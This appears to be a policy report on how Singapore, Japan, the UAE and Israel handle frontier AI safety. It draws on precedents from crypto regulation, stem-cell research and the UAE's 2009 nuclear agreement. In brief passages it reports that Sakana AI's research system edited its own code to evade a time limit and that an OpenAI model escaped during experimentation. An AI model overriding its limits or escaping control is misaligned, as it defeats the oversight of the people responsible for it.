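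It is hard to trace a budget or law to the Consensus. Nation Thailand's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026) reports that in January the government promised over S$1 billion for public AI research until 2030. The priorities include responsible AI and more efficient systems, so safety will get only part of the money, and the government did not link the decision to the Consensus. During the week of the second meeting, Singapore also announced a programme to accredit outside AI testers, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Accreditation could help customers identify competent testers, but the programme doesn't require developers to hire any.

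The 2026 contributors acknowledged this limit. They wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods would not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. This conclusion is awkward for the host because its own frontier policy relies on companies choosing to use good methods.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan has tried to get developers to adopt common practices through the Hiroshima AI Process, which it started as chair of the G7 in 2023. That October, the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. The actions include testing models before and after release, publishing their abilities and limits, and protecting model weights from theft.

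At first, outsiders had no way to know who followed the code, so in February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, opened a reporting scheme. A company answers a seven-part questionnaire on topics such as how it identifies risks, secures its systems and handles incidents. The OECD publishes the answers so that customers, researchers and governments can compare them.

Twenty organisations reported in the first round that spring, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, seven Japanese companies, the Israeli developer AI21 and a private school in South Korea. None were from Singapore or the UAE. The breadth is encouraging in one way, but a scheme that suits both OpenAI and a school can't cover biological weapons in much depth.

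The OECD does not verify the answers. A developer can truthfully write that it uses red teaming without revealing that the red team broke the safeguards in ten minutes, and it faces no penalty for leaving out an embarrassing incident. An employee or journalist might expose a false answer, but a vague answer avoids that risk.

The scheme may have more effect if governments use it in law. If Japan counts Hiroshima reports towards its planned legal duty, as Anthropic has asked, the state could gain the power to question answers that companies now give voluntarily. One of the better arguments for starting with soft law is that governments can later build binding law from it in this way.

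Singapore has spread its practices mainly through neighbouring governments. It chairs the AI governance working group of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and led work on regional guides to traditional and generative AI. These may help governments that have few AI specialists. The guides are voluntary, so Singapore is also spreading its preference for guidance over binding rules.

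### Which developers have set limits?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are plans for dealing with dangerous abilities in their models. The useful frameworks contain thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which the developer must add protection or stop. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, the Abu Dhabi body that developed the Falcon models, signed.

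G42 published its safety framework in February 2025. The framework sets thresholds for help with biological threats and for offensive cyber abilities, and links them to levels of protection against misuse and theft. G42 must restrict a model's release if it can't reach the required protection against misuse, and must pause further development if it can't reach the required protection against theft. On paper, these commitments are comparable to those of the American laboratories and stricter than anything Emirati law requires.

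Nobody outside G42 knows how well the framework would work under pressure. None of its models is publicly known to have reached a threshold, as expected for models that are not at the frontier. If one did, G42 itself would have to declare it, and its chairman, who might have to approve a costly pause, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Tenants of its data centres, such as OpenAI, follow their own frameworks.

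The Technology Innovation Institute made the same promise in Seoul, but it is not among the twelve companies whose frameworks the evaluator METR compared in December 2025. Thresholds would be particularly useful for the institute because it publishes the weights of many of its models, so it has to find any dangerous ability before release.

| Developer | Base | Seoul commitments, 2024 | In METR's comparison, December 2025 | Hiroshima report, first round |
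|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | UAE | Yes | Yes | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | Yes | No | No |
| AI21 | Israel | No | No | Yes |
| Sakana AI | Japan | No | No | No |

AI21 and Sakana AI need elaborate thresholds less than the largest laboratories do, because their models are further from the frontier, but they can still have safety problems. Sakana AI reported in 2024 that its automated research system had sometimes edited its own code to get round a time limit, and recommended running such systems in isolation. Publishing this helped other developers, arguably more than another general statement of principles would have.

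The companies with the most detailed safety frameworks aren't always in the countries with the most AI rules. G42 has the most detailed framework of these companies, yet it is based in the UAE, which has no general AI law. G42 had an unusual reason to write a framework, since it depended on American chips and partners. A framework adopted for that reason can still be good, but G42's commitment to it may weaken if its partners stop caring about it.

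### Who signed the Paris Declaration?

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted leaders, company executives and researchers to discuss AI safety. They issued the Paris Declaration, also called the Paris Call, which Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives in full. It has three main commitments:

- Governments, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It should cover misuse for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control. They will publish evaluation results that are not sensitive in a standard format.
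- Everyone involved accepts responsibility according to their role. Developers will disclose known risks, support outside evaluation where appropriate, and have ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use.
- They will share information about serious incidents and warning signs. Governments will offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

Including internal use is a real advance, since OpenAI's model escaped while it was still an experiment. The commitments are otherwise cautious. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth. The declaration also contains no shared limits on risk. The signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this means little in a country without such standards.

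Early reports disagreed about who had signed. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported on 11 November that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had not signed. The first official list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), also omitted Japan, naming only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. But the declaration was open to new signatories, and the Dutch government's list of 10 November adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone.

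The Dutch list is probably better. The Canadian copy lacks the word "verification" in a passage where the Dutch copy and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) have it, which suggests that the Canadian copy is an earlier version. Japan also had good reason to sign. *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) reports that Takaichi called for joint work on cyberattacks and loss of control, and said that Japan wanted to host an AI summit soon. The lists also differ on Sakana AI, which appears only on the Canadian one.

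The UAE, Singapore and Israel are on neither list. The belief that the UAE signed may come from a different text. The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reports that it joined a French declaration on children's safety at about the same time.

| Country | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Paris Declaration, Dutch list of 10 November 2026 |
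|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Signed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Japan | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Singapore | Signed | Signed | Not listed |
| UAE | Signed | Signed | Not listed |

All four countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, the first summit statement to recognise the possibility of catastrophic harm from frontier AI. The 2025 Paris statement was mostly about inclusive and sustainable AI. Israel is not on the Canadian Prime Minister's list of signatories to the Paris statement, and the United States and Britain did not sign it.

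It is unclear why Israel, Singapore and the UAE stayed out of the 2026 declaration. Loyalty to Washington may be part of the reason, since the US treasury secretary joined the meeting but the United States did not sign. It can't be the whole reason, because Japan and Britain signed and are close American allies too. Some governments may have been slow, or not been asked in time. But Israel, Singapore and the UAE could evidently act quickly to protect technology from theft, since less than a week later they all signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) covers the signing from the Emirati side.

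### Good hosts with little leverage

A sceptic could accept that all this work is competent but doubt that it makes frontier AI safer. Singapore's institute tests models that anyone can download and can't require developers to give it access to other models. The Consensus only suggests topics for researchers to study, nobody checks the Hiroshima reports, and G42 has never visibly halted anything because of its thresholds. The developers of the most dangerous models are in the United States and China, and those governments have far more influence over them than second movers do. On this view, conferences in Singapore may even do some harm by making voluntary cooperation look more effective than it is.

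The sceptics have a fairly strong case, particularly on adoption. None of the published exercises documents a leading developer changing a frontier model because of a Singaporean or Japanese test. A developer could have made such a change privately, but a government that wanted to prove its method works would have reason to publicise it.

The best reply is that few places can still host both American and Chinese experts. Google, Meta and China all stayed out of the Paris Declaration, yet researchers from Google DeepMind, Meta and several Chinese companies had signed the 2026 Consensus about four months earlier. Signing a research agenda is much easier than signing a political commitment, so the comparison slightly overstates Singapore's success. But if the American and Chinese governments ever negotiated limits, they could start from an agreement between their experts on how to test for loss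 of control. A country that had just imposed its own rules on both sides' companies might find it harder to host those experts.

Singapore's work on languages also adds something that would otherwise be missing, at least in part. American developers have less reason to test their models in Khmer than in English, and few governments have both the native speakers and the technical staff to do it. The obvious improvement would be to test whether current frontier models will help with cyberattacks and biological weapons when asked in those languages, and to name the models that do. Singapore could do some of this with the ordinary commercial versions, without a new law or anyone's permission, though developers might object under their terms of use.

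Being a neutral host doesn't justify a country having no binding rules at home. Japan is drafting penalties while taking part in the same network and leading the Hiroshima process, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI still came to discuss the draft bill. If it becomes law, a failed safety test could lead to a government order in Japan but only to a report in Singapore.

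## Did light rules attract risky activity in earlier technologies?

None of the four second movers has had a frontier AI disaster, so nobody knows how their governments would respond to one. Those governments have a longer record in cryptocurrency and stem-cell medicine, where several of them competed for companies and scientists. Light rules helped attract risky crypto businesses and drew some stem-cell scientists to Singapore, though far fewer scientists than many Americans feared. Governments mostly tightened their rules later, often after customers had lost money or patients had received treatments that didn't work.

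### Japan: crypto rules after two disasters

Japan had no law on crypto exchanges when Mt. Gox, a Tokyo company that had once handled most of the world's bitcoin trading, went bankrupt in February 2014. Amaya (2022), in *Regulating the crypto assets landscape in Japan*, puts the loss at $480 million. Mt. Gox did not come to Japan for light rules, since its French owner already lived in Tokyo. But without a law, no regulator checked whether the company still had its customers' bitcoin.

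In 2016 Japan's parliament passed a law requiring crypto exchanges to register, check their customers' identity, hold a minimum amount of capital and keep customers' assets separate from their own. It took effect in April 2017. Amaya, a senior official at Japan's financial regulator, also attributes the law to international pressure. In June 2015 the G7 had promised to regulate virtual currencies, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, had issued guidance on them. Chambers' *Blockchain 2023* describes Japan as the first country with a regulatory framework for crypto, which makes it a first mover here, partly because it had suffered an early disaster.

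In January 2018 thieves stole $530 million from Coincheck, another Tokyo exchange, which had kept the coins on a system connected to the internet. The regulator had let Coincheck trade while it considered the company's application to register. Parliament passed stricter rules in 2019, and they took effect in May 2020.

The rule that later mattered most was asset segregation, which means keeping customers' property separate from the company's. Suppose a customer gives an exchange 100,000 yen and one bitcoin:

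1. The exchange puts the yen in a trust. The trustee holds the money for the customer, so the exchange can't spend it and the exchange's creditors can't claim it.
2. The exchange keeps at least 95% of its customers' crypto in "cold wallets", which have no internet connection and which hackers therefore can't reach remotely.
3. For the crypto that stays online, the exchange sets aside an equal amount of its own.
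4. An auditor checks that the exchange has really kept everything separate.

FTX, an exchange based in the Bahamas, collapsed in November 2022 because it had secretly passed billions of dollars of its customers' money to its founder's trading firm. Its Japanese arm had kept customers' cash in a trust and their crypto in cold wallets, according to FTX Japan's *Notice on Administrative Action* (2023). Japan's regulator also ordered FTX Japan to hold its assets in Japan and not to spend them unduly (Financial Services Agency Japan, 2022), which made it hard for the failing parent company to pull the money out.

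FTX Japan was the first FTX company to resume customer withdrawals, about three months after halting them, according to Blockworks' *FTX Japan Becomes First in Group To Resume Withdrawals*. Most of FTX's other customers waited until 2025 or later for their first payment. The segregation rule may not fully explain the difference, because FTX Japan was also solvent, with net assets of roughly 10 billion yen ($74 million) according to Bloomberg's *FTX unit in Japan becomes first to resume customer withdrawals* (2023). But the rule is probably one reason that money was still there.

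Japan's strictness also sent some business elsewhere. Binance had left China after the government shut down exchanges there in 2017, and it was serving Japanese customers without registering. After Japan's regulator issued a warning in March 2018, Binance announced a move to Malta. It remained one of the world's largest exchanges, and in 2023 it pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking anti-money-laundering law. Still, the industry survived in Japan, which had 30 licensed exchanges in March 2023.

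### Singapore: risky firms with customers abroad

Two of the companies at the centre of the 2022 crypto crash were based in Singapore. One of them was Terraform Labs, whose South Korean founders registered it there in 2018, a few months after South Korea banned companies from raising money by selling new digital coins. The ban was probably one reason for their choice, along with Singapore's low taxes and many investors.

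Terraform designed its main coin, TerraUSD, to stay worth one dollar. Anyone could swap one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of a sister coin, Luna, which the system created on demand. In May 2022 so many people swapped at once that new Luna flooded the market, and both coins became almost worthless within days. Holders lost about $40 billion, at least on paper. Three Arrows Capital, a Singapore hedge fund that had bet borrowed money on Luna and other crypto, collapsed the next month, owing its creditors around $3.5 billion.

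The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, had not licensed Terraform. It had registered Three Arrows as a small fund manager, a category with lighter rules. In June 2022, it reprimanded the fund for giving false information and managing more money than the category allowed. Most people who lost money on Terraform's coins lived outside Singapore.

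MAS had already told crypto companies in January 2022 to stop advertising to the general public. In 2023 it announced that exchanges would have to hold customers' assets in trust and could no longer lend ordinary customers money to buy tokens. These measures protected people in Singapore, but a company with a Singapore address still needed no licence if it sold tokens only to foreigners.

MAS closed this gap on 30 June 2025. The Star's *MAS clarifies new digital token regulations* (2025) reported that companies serving only foreign customers had to get a licence or stop, and that MAS would generally not issue one. In a statement reproduced by Caproasia, MAS said that such businesses carry a higher risk of money laundering and that a regulator can't properly supervise a company whose main activity is abroad.

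The change was less sudden than it looked. CMS's *Singapore's June 30 Hard Deadline for Crypto Firms Serving Overseas Customers* (2025) notes that parliament had passed the underlying law in 2022. The vote came in April, a month before TerraUSD collapsed, and the law was largely meant to meet newer FATF standards. Singapore therefore acted on this risk before its worst crypto failure, but took more than three years to put the rule into effect. When some companies began to relocate, MAS replied that they should not have been surprised, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Digital token service providers relocating should not be surprised at new licensing rule*, and it was evidently willing to lose their business.

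### The UAE: a new regulator and the grey list

In March 2022, Dubai set up the Virtual Assets Regulatory Authority, one of the first regulators in the world to deal only with crypto. Its detailed rules, issued in February 2023, require a licence for each activity, such as running an exchange, storing customers' coins or lending, and set standards for marketing and protecting customers' assets. Many crypto companies wanted a government that would give them a licence at all, and Dubai advertised itself as one, though having a dedicated regulator doesn't mean its rules were light.

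Several crypto companies moved to Dubai or planned to. Three Arrows announced a move from Singapore shortly before it collapsed. Dubai's regulator approved FTX for a limited licence in summer 2022 and revoked it that autumn, before FTX had taken on any customers under it. The exchange Bybit announced in March 2022 that it would move its headquarters from Singapore to Dubai. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, the largest crypto theft up to then. Bybit borrowed enough to keep paying its customers.

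In the same month that Dubai created its regulator, the FATF put the UAE on its "grey list" of countries with serious weaknesses in fighting money laundering. Listing brings no formal sanctions, but foreign banks check transactions with a listed country more carefully, which is expensive for a financial centre. The UAE responded with more investigations, larger fines and better records of who owns companies, and the FATF took it off the list in February 2024. This shows that an outside body can push a country to enforce rules it might otherwise neglect. It doesn't prove that Dubai's crypto rules were too lax, because the FATF was at least as worried about gold and property as about crypto.

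| Failure | Approximate loss | Later rule | Time from failure to rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mt. Gox, Japan, February 2014 | $480 million | Registration and separate customer assets, April 2017 | 3 years 2 months |
| Coincheck, Japan, January 2018 | $530 million | Trusts and 95% of crypto offline, May 2020 | 2 years 4 months |
| Terraform, Singapore, May 2022 | $40 billion | Licence for firms serving only foreigners, June 2025 (law already passed) | 3 years 1 month |

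### Stem cells: did American scientists leave?

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, so scientists hope to use them to repair damaged hearts and nerves. Because deriving a new line of these cells usually destroys an embryo, President George W. Bush announced on 9 August 2001 that federal money could pay only for research on cell lines that already existed. He spoke of more than 60 lines, but five years later only 21 had been approved for funding. Private companies, charities and states could still fund work on new lines, though universities had to keep that work physically separate from federal projects.

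People objected to this research on ethical grounds, and few thought it endangered the public. The episode therefore helps show whether scientists move, but it is weak evidence about where dangerous work goes.

Singapore, which had liberal stem-cell laws and a government eager to build a biomedical industry, recruited several well-known American researchers. California Healthline's *Singapore Draws Stem Cell Researchers* names Edward Holmes, dean of the medical school at the University of California, San Diego, and Judith Swain, another dean there. *Science in Singapore* describes the move of Neal Copeland and Nancy Jenkins, who had spent 20 years at the US National Cancer Institute and complained that politics and budget cuts had made funding too hard to get. They studied cancer, so the stem-cell laws can explain only part of their decision, and they returned to the United States in 2011.

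*Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) reports a survey of whether ordinary stem-cell scientists were also thinking of leaving. It compared 365 American stem-cell scientists with 1,029 biomedical scientists in less controversial fields. Among heads of laboratories, 34% of the stem-cell scientists expected to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% of the others. Stem-cell scientists in states with restrictive laws rated their likelihood of leaving 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale, after Levine adjusted for age, tenure and similar factors.

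California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006) quotes the survey's results on job offers. Heads of stem-cell laboratories were 5.3 times as likely as their counterparts in other fields to have had an offer from abroad in the previous year. But 34% of the offers to stem-cell scientists were for jobs in California, where voters had approved $3 billion for the field in 2004.

Scientists who had offers or plans to move did not necessarily do so, and only 35% of the stem-cell scientists contacted gave usable answers. Researchers' published addresses later showed a brief rise in departures from the United States around 2003 but no clear lasting increase. Levine's respondents also cared more about good collaborators and facilities than about state funding or friendly laws. AI researchers similarly put professional opportunities first.

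### Did American research suffer?

Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An international gap in human ES cell research*, searched 1,392 articles published between November 1998 and the end of 2004 and found 132 that reported using or deriving human embryonic stem cells. From 2002 on, scientists outside the United States published significantly more of them. But American and foreign institutions were entering the field at similar rates, and American papers appeared in more influential journals on average. A count of papers also can't show that American funding policy caused the gap, because other countries were catching up in many sciences at the time.

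Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, dealt with this problem by comparing stem cells with RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. Both fields took off in 1998 after a breakthrough in the United States, but only stem cells faced funding limits. Furman and colleagues started with 16 key stem-cell papers and 51 on RNA interference, and counted how many later papers from the United States and from elsewhere cited each. For example, if American scientists wrote half of the follow-up papers on RNA interference but a third of those on stem cells, the ratio of American to foreign papers would be one to one for RNA interference and one to two for stem cells, which counts as a 50% shortfall.

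From 2002 to 2007, American output was about 35–40% below what Furman and colleagues would have expected. The shortfall was 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007. In 2007 alone, it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

The recovery came mainly from the 25 leading American universities and from collaboration with foreign scientists. Those universities raised private money and almost fully recovered, while other institutions did not. Joint papers with foreign scientists fell in 2001 but not afterwards, probably because a partner abroad could work with cells that American federal money couldn't pay for. Furman and colleagues can't separate the effect of the funding limits on the initial fall from the effect of uncertainty about what the new president would decide.

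Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, were more optimistic. They examined 1,847 papers published up to 2010 and found that American scientists contributed to 34% of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. They concluded that the policy had no significant effect on total output. The two results are compatible because Vakili and colleagues covered a longer period, and most of the papers they counted appeared after the early slump and after several states had begun to fund the work. They also cite evidence that Americans did lose ground in deriving new cell lines, the activity the policy targeted most directly.

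Singapore and Israel gained the most for their size. Each contributed to 4% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells but only 1% of other stem-cell papers. Levine suggested in comments published by Georgia Tech that Singapore and China probably chose the field partly because the United States was moving so tentatively. Singapore's 4% was only about 75 papers over twelve years. A small country with light rules and plenty of money could build a niche, while the United States kept its lead and most of its scientists.

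### Japan's conditional approvals

Japan had fairly strict rules on embryonic stem cells and contributed less to that field than to other stem-cell research. In 2014 it tried to take the lead in regenerative medicine by making it easier to sell treatments. Two laws took effect that November. One regulates clinics that offer regenerative treatments, and the other allows a company to sell a new treatment before proving that it works.

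Under Japan's early approval scheme for regenerative medicine, a company has to show that its product is acceptably safe and likely to be effective. It then gets a conditional approval for up to seven years, according to guidance from PMDA, Japan's medicines agency, and collects more evidence while it sells the product. National health insurance covers the treatment during this period. At the end, the government grants or refuses full approval. *Japan's Conditional/Time‐Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine* (Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025) traces the scheme to an economic growth policy, since the government wanted Japan to lead the world in these treatments.

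In September 2015, Japan conditionally approved HeartSheet, a patch of the patient's own muscle cells for severe heart failure, after a trial with seven patients and no control group. Five patients' hearts pumped as well as before and the other two got worse, but the government concluded that the treatment could be expected to work. Each treatment cost 14.76 million yen, or about $99,000.

HeartSheet's manufacturer, Terumo, had five years to compare at least 60 treated patients with 120 others. Halfway through, it had recruited fewer than ten, according to *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand*, and the government extended the deadline by three years. Terumo submitted data on 49 treated patients and 102 others. The data did not show that HeartSheet prolonged life or improved the heart's pumping. On 19 July 2024 a government committee recommended refusing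 full approval, according to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Report on the Deliberation Results*. Terumo stopped selling the product.

Collategene, a gene therapy for blocked arteries in the legs, received conditional approval in March 2019. Follow-up research also failed to confirm its benefits, and its developer, AnGes, stopped selling it in June 2024, according to Pharma Japan. Two of the first four products with conditional approval therefore left the market within a month of each other.

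This can be read as a success, because the government set a deadline, demanded evidence and removed HeartSheet when the evidence was bad. Hakariya and colleagues agree that the final decision was scientifically fair, but doubt that HeartSheet should ever have been on sale. It stayed on the market for almost nine years, and patients paid part of the cost of what was in effect an experiment. At the list price, 49 treatments cost about 720 million yen.

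Japan's conditional approval scheme for regenerative medicine seems to have attracted some business from abroad. SanBio, which began in California and later moved its headquarters to Tokyo, received conditional approval for a brain-injury treatment in July 2024, according to PMDA's *List of Approved Regenerative Medical Products*. Japan's attractions probably included a faster route to market, investors and commercial partners. Elevidys, an American gene therapy for muscular dystrophy, received conditional approval in May 2025.

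Japan has reformed the scheme but kept it. The health ministry issued its first detailed guidance on conditional approvals in March 2024, almost ten years after the law took effect, according to *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy*. In January 2026 the government also set new pricing rules for these products, after an advisory panel backed halving the profit element, according to headlines on Pharma Japan's *Japan Panel Says No to Full Approval of HeartSheet* page. Two months later Japan gave conditional approval to the first treatments made from reprogrammed adult cells, as The Medicine Maker's *Japan clears first iPSC therapies for clinical use* reports. One treats Parkinson's disease. The other is a heart patch from the Osaka group that helped develop HeartSheet, and the group had tested the patch on eight patients.

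### What carries over to frontier AI

Governments could learn from these failures because somebody noticed the harm, the harm stayed limited, and they had time to change the rules afterwards. Customers of Mt. Gox knew something was wrong when they couldn't withdraw their bitcoin. Terumo had to track how long its patients lived. People who bought Luna could lose everything they had put in, but their losses hardly affected the world economy.

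Some harm from AI is similar, such as cyberattacks on companies and hospitals, which are often visible and mostly repairable. Japan's government is responding to these attacks with a bill, much as it responded to the Coincheck theft. For such harm, the crypto record gives some reason to expect second movers to tighten their rules after a few bad experiences.

It is much less reassuring about the worst frontier risks. A victim of an engineered virus may never have used AI, and no fund can compensate people for a pandemic. If somebody copies a dangerous model's weights, the developer still has the original and may not notice the theft. The pace is also a problem, because frontier developers release several generations of models in the time these earlier corrections took. The crypto rules took effect two to three years after the failures, and HeartSheet was on sale for almost nine years.

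These examples also reflect a selection effect. Historians can study how governments recovered from crypto crashes and useless treatments because those failures were survivable. A technology whose first major failure was a worldwide catastrophe could not have left a reassuring record of later reforms.

Frontier laboratories probably can't move as easily as crypto exchanges, which need little more than some staff, a bank and rented servers. But a company that downloads a capable model, removes its safeguards and sells access to it would be almost as mobile. It could register in one country and serve customers in others, as Terraform did. Japan's planned AI bill may leave this gap, and Singapore's 2025 crypto rule is an example of how to close it.

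FTX Japan is the most encouraging example, because the host country protected customers without controlling the foreign parent company. The UAE or Japan could similarly require every data centre on its soil to guard model weights, keep logs and be able to shut a model down, even if the developer objected. These rules would protect people less completely than a Japanese trust protects yen when a parent company collapses, because securing one copy of a model does nothing about copies in other countries.

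Conditional approval could also be useful for AI. A government could let a developer release a model to a limited group for six months and extend the permission only if independent tests and incident reports were good. HeartSheet shows how this can go wrong when the initial evidence is too weak and the deadline too flexible. Hakariya and colleagues want follow-up trials to begin before a medicine gets conditional approval. For AI, this would mean having testers and a reporting system in place before the release. The permission would also have to exclude publishing the weights, because nobody could recall them.

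Outside pressure also did much to tighten crypto rules. Japan's first law followed G7 and FATF decisions as well as the Mt. Gox collapse, Singapore wrote its rule on foreign customers largely to meet FATF standards, and the UAE improved its enforcement while it was on the grey list. In frontier AI, other governments could complain if a country hosted a laboratory that skipped its safety tests, but no body like FATF regularly inspects countries' AI rules and penalises those that ignore its findings.

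## Have follower states accepted strict limits in return for a technology?

In a binding 2009 agreement, the UAE gave up the most dangerous parts of nuclear technology so that it could have nuclear power. An international inspectorate checks that the UAE complies, but nobody does this kind of checking for frontier AI. Over the same period, Israel had a spyware licensing law that looked strict, yet customers of Israeli spyware companies spied on journalists and officials.

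### What the UAE gave up

A country can run nuclear power plants on imported fuel without enriching uranium (raising the share of the isotope that splits easily) or reprocessing used fuel (extracting its plutonium). Both processes have civilian uses, but they can also produce the material for a bomb. Most reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%.

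The United States can't export reactors or reactor fuel to a country without a "123 agreement", named after a section of its Atomic Energy Act. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) explains that the Act sets nine conditions for such agreements, including that the buyer must get American approval before enriching or reprocessing material it received under the agreement. The UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing altogether, which the Act does not require.

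The Emirati government had already announced in 2008 that it would rely on imported fuel. American and Emirati negotiators signed a first text in January 2009, then reopened it, mainly to turn that policy into a legal duty. The final text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), runs for 30 years and has four main parts:

- **The promise:** The UAE may not have enrichment or reprocessing plants on its territory, whoever supplies the equipment.
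- **The inspections:** The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects all nuclear activities in the UAE. The UAE also had to bring the Additional Protocol, a wider set of inspection rights, into force before the US government would license any export.
- **The penalty:** If the UAE seriously breaks the agreement, the United States can stop cooperating, demand its equipment and material back, and end the agreement with 90 days' notice. It must pay a fair price for whatever it takes back.
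- **The afterlife:** The main limits continue after the agreement ends, for as long as usable American equipment or material remains in the country.

The Additional Protocol matters because ordinary inspections mostly check that a country still has the nuclear material it declared. Iraq and North Korea showed in the early 1990s that a government could pursue weapons elsewhere. Under the protocol, inspectors can also visit uranium mines and workshops that make centrifuges, take environmental samples, and ask to see sites the government never declared. If the IAEA stopped inspecting, the agreement would let American inspectors take over.

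The UAE ordered four reactors for its Barakah plant from South Korea in December 2009, and the last one began commercial operation in 2024. Together they produce about a quarter of the country's electricity. The US government had a say in the sale because the South Korean design contains American technology.

Taking back a working reactor would be close to impossible, so the realistic threat is to cut off fuel, parts and technical help. The UAE buys fuel from several countries, and the threat would work much better if the other suppliers joined in. There is no public sign that the UAE has broken its promise. Keeping it has been fairly easy, because the country had no enrichment plant to close.

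### A neighbour with better terms

The UAE's negotiators worried that a neighbour might later get the same reactors with fewer limits, so they obtained a clause in which the United States confirms that no other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons will get better terms. If one does, the UAE can ask for the details and for talks on amending its own agreement. The US government must hold those talks but can refuse any changes, so the ban remains unless both sides agree to change it.

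A clause like this makes strict terms easier to accept. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that conditions beyond those in international treaties make a nuclear programme harder to defend politically, especially on grounds of sovereignty. A government can defend such conditions more easily if its rivals accept them too. But one generous deal can weaken an older, stricter one.

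American officials called the UAE's terms the "gold standard" and hoped that other countries would copy them. Eleven partners have signed agreements with the United States since the UAE did. Taiwan accepted a similar ban in 2013, but most of the others did not. A ban would have made little sense for Britain and China, which already have nuclear weapons. South Korea's 2015 agreement left open a route to enrichment, and the two governments are now discussing how much South Korea may do.

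Saudi Arabia once seemed likely to follow the UAE. In a preliminary arrangement in 2008, it agreed not to pursue sensitive nuclear technologies (Arms Control Association, 2009). For years after that, the US government insisted on stronger inspections and a ban on enrichment and reprocessing (Congressional Research Service, 2026). But in July 2026, the two governments signed an agreement without either condition.

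According to the Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the deal, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement if both governments consent in writing after a two-year joint study. Enrichment would be limited to 5% at first, and the limit could rise to 20% after another study. Saudi Arabia doesn't have to adopt the Additional Protocol. Instead, the IAEA gets extra inspection rights only at sites where the two countries work together, and apparently no right to visit undeclared sites. This is worrying because the Saudi crown prince said in 2018 that his country would quickly follow if Iran built a bomb.

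Defenders of the deal usually argue that Russia or China would otherwise supply Saudi Arabia and require fewer safeguards. The Arms Control Association replies that neither has supplied enrichment technology so far, and that both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 exporting states whose guidelines discourage such sales. Those guidelines are not binding, however, and an American exception would make it easier for others to ignore them. Russia also has a commercial reason to refuse, since it likes to sell fuel for the whole life of its reactors.

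The U.S.-Saudi nuclear deal allows for enrichment but does not promise it. President Trump wrote on 23 July that "there will be no enrichment of material", according to the American Nuclear Society's *Saudi Arabia, U.S. sign civil nuclear energy deal*. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (3 December 2026) predicts that the agreement will enter into force later that month, though the next Congress could still obstruct it. Once it is in force, the UAE will have a good argument for reopening the terms of its own deal.

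### Japan and Israel made different choices

| Country | Enrichment and reprocessing | Inspections | 123 agreement with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Banned on its territory | All nuclear activities, with the Additional Protocol | In force since 2009 |
| Saudi Arabia | Enrichment possible after a joint study | Standard inspections, with extra rights at shared sites | Signed July 2026, not yet in force |
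| Japan | Has plants for both | All nuclear activities, with the Additional Protocol | Current one in force since 1988 |
| Israel | No treaty limits | A few sites, but not its main reactor at Dimona | None in force |

Japan accepted inspections but kept its fuel cycle. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States gave Japan 30 years' advance consent to ship used fuel to Europe for reprocessing. Japan also has advance consent to reprocess at home. It now owns roughly 45 tons of plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. Japan could bargain for these terms partly because it had started reprocessing before the US Congress tightened the law in 1978. A country that already has a sensitive technology will want far more in return for giving it up than one that has only considered building it.

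Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which every member except five promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. It is widely believed to have them, though its government neither confirms nor denies this. American law generally requires a buyer outside the five to accept inspections of all its nuclear activities, so Israel can't buy American power reactors, and it has no nuclear power plants. Israel evidently preferred keeping its nuclear site at Dimona free of inspections to having access to those reactors. Withholding a technology only works on a government that wants it more than what it would have to give up.

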